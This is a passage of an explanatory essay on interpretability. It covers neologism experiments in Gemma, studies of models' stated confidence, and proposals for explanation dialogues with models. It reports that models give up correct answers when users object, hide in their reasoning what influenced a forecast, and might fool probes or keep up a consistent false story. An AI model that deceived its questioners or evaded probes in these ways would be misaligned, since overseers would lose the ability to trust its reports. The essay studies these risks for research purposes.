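Training changed only the new token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, to make the example answers more probable and the model's usual answers less so. Because the model's other weights stayed fixed, what it later writes about the word depends on how those weights process the new embedding.

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven behaviours, using 2,100 examples for each, and tested them on 100 new questions. They measured success as the share of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples that a word closed:

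gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score)

Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences per answer, while the training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought Gemma's average down to 15.8 would close (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9) = 65 percent of the gap. The result exceeds 100 percent if a word moves the average past that of the training examples.

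### Asking what the word means

None of the training examples described the new word, so Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma about it in a questionnaire. Its four kinds of question asked for synonyms, a description of the answers, the tone Gemma would use, and an instruction that would cause the same behaviour. Each kind came in three versions. One had no added explanation, one said the user wanted to understand Gemma's behaviour, and one said the user wanted to understand it as a language model. The researchers also prefilled the opening words of each reply. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then condensed the replies into a single instruction, using Gemma's replies to almost identical questions without the new word as a comparison.

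A fluent description might be made up, so Hewitt and colleagues tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the new word, a method they call plug-in evaluation. If the description captures what the word means to Gemma, it should change Gemma's behaviour in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed by each new word, its description and the best synonym tested.

| Behaviour | New word | Description | Best synonym |
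|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Using "like" often | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing to answer | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves. However, Gemini wrote them, and it could have inferred a behaviour from the style of Gemma's replies rather than from Gemma's own account of it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", because Gemma used the word constantly while answering the questionnaire. It may also have happened with flattery. In one reply, Gemma described its flattering answers as almost robotic and overly formal, but many of its other replies were full of compliments that Gemini could have used.

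A description can also pass the test while describing something other than the concept the model was trained on. The training examples of wrong answers came from a model instructed to make factual errors or other serious mistakes. The description told Gemma to reply with random words, strings of characters and broken sentences, and not to give coherent explanations. Such answers also score high for being wrong, which probably helps explain the 127 percent. Plug-in evaluation compares how two prompts affect one measured property, and very different instructions can have the same effect on it.

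### Synonyms that work only for machines

Some of the synonyms work for the model but look odd to people. In an informal test, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's response included "lack", along with a made-up claim that the new word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its answers shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word "lack" also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

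Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" may not be a very alien example, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that the answer should leave things out. "Record", which Gemma also suggested for single-sentence answers, had no effect on their length, so adding just any odd word does not produce the effect.

Other odd synonyms may be left over from the start of training, when each new word had the embedding of an existing word. The word that made Gemma often use "like" started as "single". Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", and none of them closed more than 5 percent of the gap. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact" and "precise". These lists are therefore only weak evidence that the model has strange concepts of its own.

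### Judging an explanation by what a student learns

The chess filter and plug-in evaluation both judge an explanation by whether another system can use it. *Teaching Teachers How to Teach* (2025), a blog post, proposes using this kind of test to train language models. A teacher model would write an explanation of something it knows, and a student model would read it and answer questions. The teacher would earn a higher reward when the student did better. This would avoid rewarding explanations just for sounding right to people.

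Machine-only synonyms show a weakness of this test. The word "lack" would pass as a good explanation because it makes a model write short answers, even though people may not understand it. Using a different model as the student does not necessarily help, since "lack" worked on Gemini as well as Gemma. The chess student was even closer to its teacher, since it was an earlier version of the same network, and Schut acknowledges that such a student may be able to learn different things than a person can. At some point people have to be the students, which is slow and expensive.

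### When there is no word to find

Neither study has yet put into words a concept that had no human name. The grandmasters learned from examples, and Schut and colleagues say that the bishop concept combined strategies that players already knew from other contexts. The new part may have been when to use them. The seven new words in Gemma stood for behaviours that already had ordinary descriptions, and the researchers used those descriptions to produce the training examples.

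Hewitt and colleagues came closer with a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but have no everyday word for it. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28 percent when given five examples in the prompt. The published descriptions cover only the seven simpler behaviours, so it is unclear how Gemma would have described this one. A natural next step would be to find an unfamiliar direction in a model's activations, train a word on the behaviour it causes, and ask the model about the word.

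Methods that read activations also have trouble with concepts that have no word. A natural language autoencoder can describe an unfamiliar concept only in terms of familiar ones, and Schut worries that this may make every new idea look like a combination of old ones. Some of what the autoencoder's descriptions omit is probably unimportant detail, but nobody knows how much of the omitted information reflects concepts that English has no words for.

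Teaching by example doesn't require a word for the concept, but it worked in chess partly because AlphaZero's moves were worth copying. Kim chose chess because games have clear winners and ratings show who plays best. People learning from a model's examples in medicine or science would often have no comparable way to tell a valuable new concept from a mistake.

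## A student explaining to a teacher: what a dialogue about learned knowledge needs

The grandmasters could study AlphaZero's moves, but they could not ask it what the moves were meant to achieve. A teacher, however, can ask a student about an idea the student is still learning and use the answer to find the student's mistake.

### One exchange, five abilities

Suppose a student is working out which whole numbers divide exactly by 4. The student tells the teacher that the last digit probably decides it, because 4, 8, 24 and 48 all work. The student is about 70 percent sure, but 12 doesn't fit, because it also divides by 4 and ends in 2. The teacher asks what the rule implies about 14. It ends in 4, so the student expects it to divide exactly, tries it and finds a remainder. The teacher then explains that 100 divides by 4, so only the last two digits matter, and asks about a new number, 7,316.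 The student looks at the 16, says yes, and explains why the 73 makes no difference. A week later, the student still uses the new rule.

This exchange depends on five abilities. The student has access to the rule and can state it as well as apply it. Student and teacher share words such as "digit" and "divide". The student presents the rule as tentative, saying how sure they are and where it stops making sense. The student's answers to follow-up questions fit the stated rule, so the teacher can test the rule by asking about 14. Finally, the correction changes what the student does later, even with numbers that weren't in the lesson.

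### Teachback and the examination

In the 1970s the British cybernetician Gordon Pask made this kind of exchange a test of understanding. In his method, called teachback, the learner explains the topic back to the teacher. The learner has to explain how and why the idea works, not just repeat the lesson.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews related work from philosophy and psychology, including psychologist Denis Hilton's argument that an explanation is a conversation meant to close a gap in the listener's knowledge. An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues supports this. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. They gave different causes depending on whether they thought the listener already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

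The philosopher Douglas Walton wrote formal rules for explanation dialogues. Because a listener who claims to understand may be wrong, he included an examination in which the explainer questions the listener. He drew on Michael Scriven's argument that answering new questions is a better test of understanding than recalling facts. Arioua and Croitoru later added a running record of what each party has claimed and already understands, which stops the explanation from going in circles. In the example, the student is the explainer, so the teacher conducts the examination, as in teachback.

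Ordinary conversations often leave out the examination. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources that included interviews, chatbot transcripts and US Supreme Court hearings. People moved from explanation to argument and back when a listener questioned a claim. In the model Madumal and colleagues derived from these dialogues, the exchange can end as soon as the listener acknowledges the explanation. The model closely matched 101 further dialogues between people and a simulated agent. But a system that copied these conversations could stop when the listener said "I see", and Walton wanted the questions to start there. Researchers still build on Walton's framework, according to *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025).

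### Programs that explain other programs

Some early computer systems adapted their explanations to the user. Alison Cawsey's EDGE, from around 1990, explained complex principles in dialogue and kept a record of the user's knowledge and level of expertise, which it updated by asking questions and noticing requests for clarification. Cawsey tested it only informally, on a few people. A system by Moore and Paris modelled the effect of each statement on the user so that it could recover from misunderstandings. Both systems were closer to tutoring programs than to programs that explain themselves. Miller observes that later research on explaining neural networks largely abandoned dialogue.

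For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who already used tools that list which inputs mattered most in a prediction. All but one disliked being unable to have a conversation about an explanation, and all but two brought up the idea of a dialogue before the interviewers did. When asked what a dialogue system should do, 24 wanted it to say how accurate its explanations were, and 23 wanted it to remember the context and allow follow-up questions. One participant complained, "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" The interviews don't show whether a dialogue would improve these users' decisions.

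Lakkaraju and colleagues propose putting an interpreter between the user and the model. The interpreter would work out what the user is asking, run a suitable explanation algorithm and put the result into words. In their example, a user asks why a model rates 15 women over 65 at high risk of lung cancer. The system answers that smoking is the main reason, but that living in a large city also contributes. When the user is surprised, the system changes the city variable and reports that this can flip the prediction for 4 of the women.

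This design avoids the problem of self-knowledge because the second answer comes from a new experiment on the model. But it relies on inputs that already have names, such as "lives in a city". A language model's input is text, and the concepts it uses to process that text aren't labeled.

### Agentic interpretability

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should actively help a person understand it over many turns of conversation, while keeping track of what that person knows and finds confusing. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as probing, in which researchers examine a model's internals without the model helping to explain them.

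One imagined example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone, and the player could ask questions along the way.

The model is the teacher in this proposal, but it may not know the subject well when the subject is itself. Kim and colleagues concede that models have little understanding of why they do some things well and others badly, and compare them to native speakers who can't state the grammar they follow. They suggest that the person and the model could work it out together, which would make the model much more like a student with a half-formed rule than a teacher. The person would pose hypothetical cases, the model would say what it would do, and a pattern might emerge that neither could have stated at the start.

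The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues would test whether such a dialogue had worked by asking the person to predict what the model does in new cases, which amounts to Scriven's test with the model's behaviour as the subject. Comparing methods would be difficult because every person steers the conversation differently. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) criticises the approach on the same grounds, arguing that the interpretation depends on the path the conversation took, so other researchers can't easily reproduce it. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary that others can check, and using language models as stand-ins for people during development. Using stand-ins is risky because, as the neologism experiments showed, one model can make good use of a word that means little to a person.

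### Access, shared words and follow-up questions

Current models have the first of the five abilities only partly. They can sometimes state preferences they learned in training or notice a planted concept, and introspection adapters help them report more. But when models were asked to describe their general habits, their answers about themselves were hardly better than their answers about AI systems in general.

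Shared words are less of a problem for most subjects, because models learn their vocabulary from human writing. Problems arise when a concept has no word, or when the model and the person use the same word for different things. In the arithmetic lesson, such a misunderstanding would soon show up in wrong answers. It could last much longer on a subject where the questioner can't tell which answers are wrong.

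Smolin and Wilder found some encouraging evidence of consistency. Strong models' bets mostly agreed with the probabilities they stated, but this was tested in separate prompts rather than a conversation. In conversation, models sometimes give up a correct answer just because the user objects. The question about 14 worked because the student stuck to the rule long enough to see it fail. If a model drops its rule when the teacher sounds doubtful, its answer reflects only the teacher's opinion. Plunkett and colleagues avoided some of this pressure by asking each follow-up about a model's decision weights in a new conversation, but then there is no dialogue.

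### How sure the model says it is

Researchers have studied tentativeness much more closely, usually by asking models to state their confidence. A stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) adopts a definition from earlier work in which a stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal state. The difference is like the one between truthful and honest answers. A model that is internally certain of something false, and states that certainty, is faithful but badly calibrated.

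Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured calibration in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. They sorted the forecasts into groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of forecasts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model makes half of its forecasts with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of them right. It makes the other half with 60 percent confidence and gets 60 percent right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The forecasting model was overconfident, and a probe on its activations had a much lower error than its stated confidence. But the probe was trained on forecasts with known outcomes, so part of its advantage may come from correcting a general overconfidence that is also visible in the model's stated confidence.

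Other results suggest that a model's stated confidence draws on the wrong information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a single direction in a model's activations that correlated with its accuracy at 0.80, even when the model wasn't asked about confidence. The direction that governed stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it. Steering the stated confidence to fit the accuracy signal improved calibration. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chatbots with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right, and calls this a failure to read out a signal inside the model.

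It is less clear what the stated figure does reflect. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a model was in the middle of a calculation with corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence behaved more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) examined the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could not account for. That part was a better guide to whether the model would stand by an answer than to whether the answer was right. A teacher could learn something about the model from it, but would be misled by taking it as evidence about the subject.

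Models that reason at length before answering often write things like "wait, let me check", but they don't necessarily become less confident when they sound hesitant. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and compared the scores with estimates of internal confidence. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained on long reasoning transcripts, its decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its internal confidence, estimated partly from activations, rose slightly from 0.91 to 0.93. Prompts intended to make reasoning models express their confidence more faithfully, including one that told them they had privileged access to it, made almost no difference on average.

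Gani and colleagues also found that their measures of internal confidence gave different results for the same reasoning. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on how often the model produced the same step when regenerating it. They suggest that a model may not have a single uncertainty signal to put into words. If so, some of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from the choice of measure, and the problem is harder to fix.

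Expressing doubt seems to be a skill that models must learn separately. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on classical Chinese, with no chatbot training. Its internal uncertainty signal grew stronger throughout training, but it never began to express uncertainty in its writing. The same paper cites a 2022 experiment in which fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to state well-calibrated confidence levels, so models can learn to do this. But even a perfectly calibrated percentage would help a teacher less than the student's remark about 12, which pointed to the flaw in the rule. All of these studies concern how sure a model is, not whether it can say which case its understanding fails to cover.

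### Why a correction does not last

If the teacher corrects a chatbot instead, the correction becomes part of the prompt. The next reply can take it into account, but generating that reply doesn't change the model's weights. Changing them takes a separate training step, which doesn't normally happen during a conversation, so the next user gets the same model. Some products save notes and add them to later prompts, but this doesn't change the weights either.

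A model can still gain a lot from a teacher within a single conversation. In *INTERACT* (Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues, 2024), a "student" model questioned a "teacher" model about material that only the teacher could see, such as news articles and film plots too recent to be in the training data. The student took a nine-question quiz after each answer. Over five rounds, GPT-4o mini's average score on the text material rose from 48 to 74 percent. A written lesson with no questions took less effort and helped more, giving a score of 79 percent, and adding five rounds of questions to the lesson raised this only to 81. The teacher scored 90.

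Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, moved from facts to reasoning, using maths and programming problems that a large teacher model could solve and a 7-billion-parameter student usually could not. The teacher answered the student's questions but was told not to give away the solution. For one student model, the chance that at least one of five attempts was right had risen after six turns by 0.85 in maths and 0.47 in programming. Results improved further when the student showed the teacher two attempts to mark, which is the closest thing here to the correction in the arithmetic lesson. This marking helped most at the start for maths and halfway through for programming, perhaps because programming takes some exploration before feedback is useful.

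They then trained the students to ask better questions, using the questions that had led to the most correct answers. The trained students needed three fewer turns to match the untrained ones. In programming, however, talking to smaller teacher models left the student worse off than before, even though those teachers could solve the problems themselves.

These experiments test the student on the same problem the teacher has just discussed, not a new one, so the student could succeed by using the hints without learning anything that transfers. Training did change the student's weights, but only by teaching it how to ask questions. The teacher's explanations stayed in the prompt, and Ambati and colleagues call this kind of memory brittle.

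A developer could make a correction permanent by fine-tuning the model on it, but this could also change other behavior. In earlier experiments, models trained on a narrow set of bad answers became harmful in general, and models trained to cook without garlic became less able to mention it. A human student who learns the rule for 4 usually keeps the rule for 5, but a fine-tuned model might not.

### Where the comparison with a student breaks down

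A fluent partner may persuade instead of informing. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* warns that convincing reasons need not reflect the computation that produced an answer. Sarfati and colleagues found that removing an influential article from a forecasting prompt changed the forecast but not the written reasoning in 23 percent of the cases where the article had mattered most. When they made a larger version of the model answer before reasoning, its forecasts were already mostly settled. The models did better with false articles planted in the prompt, concealing their influence only 2.9 percent of the time.

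The examination is a partial defence against persuasive but false explanations. If people judge an explanation by whether it lets them predict the model's next decisions, a false one should fail on new cases. This works for questions about behaviour, because anyone can run the model on a new case, but not for the diamond in the vault, where the questioner has no independent way to check the answer.

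A human student also has reasons to be understood. A student who hides a confusion will probably fail the exam, and explaining helps the student learn. *Self-explanation is a powerful learning technique* (Jarrett, 2018) reports a meta-analysis of 64 studies with nearly 6,000 participants, which found that students often learn more by explaining something to themselves than by having a teacher explain it. A model whose weights stay fixed gets no such lasting benefit. Kim and colleagues want researchers to learn as much as they can from advanced models now, while most of them rarely show severe deception. They rely on training to make models cooperative, but training that rewards clear explanations could easily end up rewarding explanations that only seem clear.

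Most seriously, the comparison assumes that the model is honest, which is the point in question. Teachers can catch a bluffing student because they usually know the subject better, but a very capable model would know more than its questioner. A human simulator of the kind that Christiano, Cotra and Xu described could keep up a long, consistent conversation about a missing diamond as though it were still there, by working out at each turn what the questioner would expect to hear.

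Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and recommend inspective methods where the stakes are high. They also argue that keeping up a false story through extended questioning is demanding and gives the model chances to contradict itself. That is true of people, who forget what they have said, but a model has access to the whole transcript, so it may stay consistent more easily than a human liar would. The paper includes no experiment to settle this.

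### Looking inside during the conversation

Kim and colleagues' more promising answer is "open-model surgery", in which researchers would question a model while changing its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during an operation. The model's answers would then have to agree with evidence that it did not supply.

The simplest version only reads the activations. Sarfati and colleagues applied their confidence probes to the experiments in which they removed articles from the prompt. Changes in the probes' output correlated at 0.57 with changes in the model's forecasts, compared with 0.22 for changes in the written reasoning. The probes also predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time, including when the reasoning concealed it. A probe like this could run alongside each reply in a conversation. If a reply gave 95 percent confidence and the probe gave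 60 percent, the questioner would know to ask more about that answer.

In a stronger version, researchers would alter the model's activations and ask again. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and its explanation is that the applicant's income was too low. Researchers could weaken the model's representation of income and repeat the question. If income was the reason, the decision should become more favourable and the explanation should change too. If the decision changes but the explanation stays the same, the explanation did not come from the state that produced the decision. Lindsey's experiments with planted concepts already combine an intervention with a question, but the best models detected the change only about a fifth of the time.

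Such checks would help most against persuasion, because a probe's reading doesn't depend on how well the model writes. They would help less against deliberate deception, because probes learn from cases where people know the answer, and two established lie detectors did no better than chance on models fine-tuned to lie. Developers also couldn't safely train a model until its words agreed with the probe, since the model might learn to change the internal activity the probe reads instead of changing what it says.

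Probes are also hard to use in a dialogue. Someone has to build each one before the conversation starts, for a question they expect to ask, but a good follow-up question depends on the previous answer. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need the question in advance, so it could in principle be used for follow-up questions. But its explanations are more reliable about themes than about details, and a teacher's follow-up question is often about a detail.
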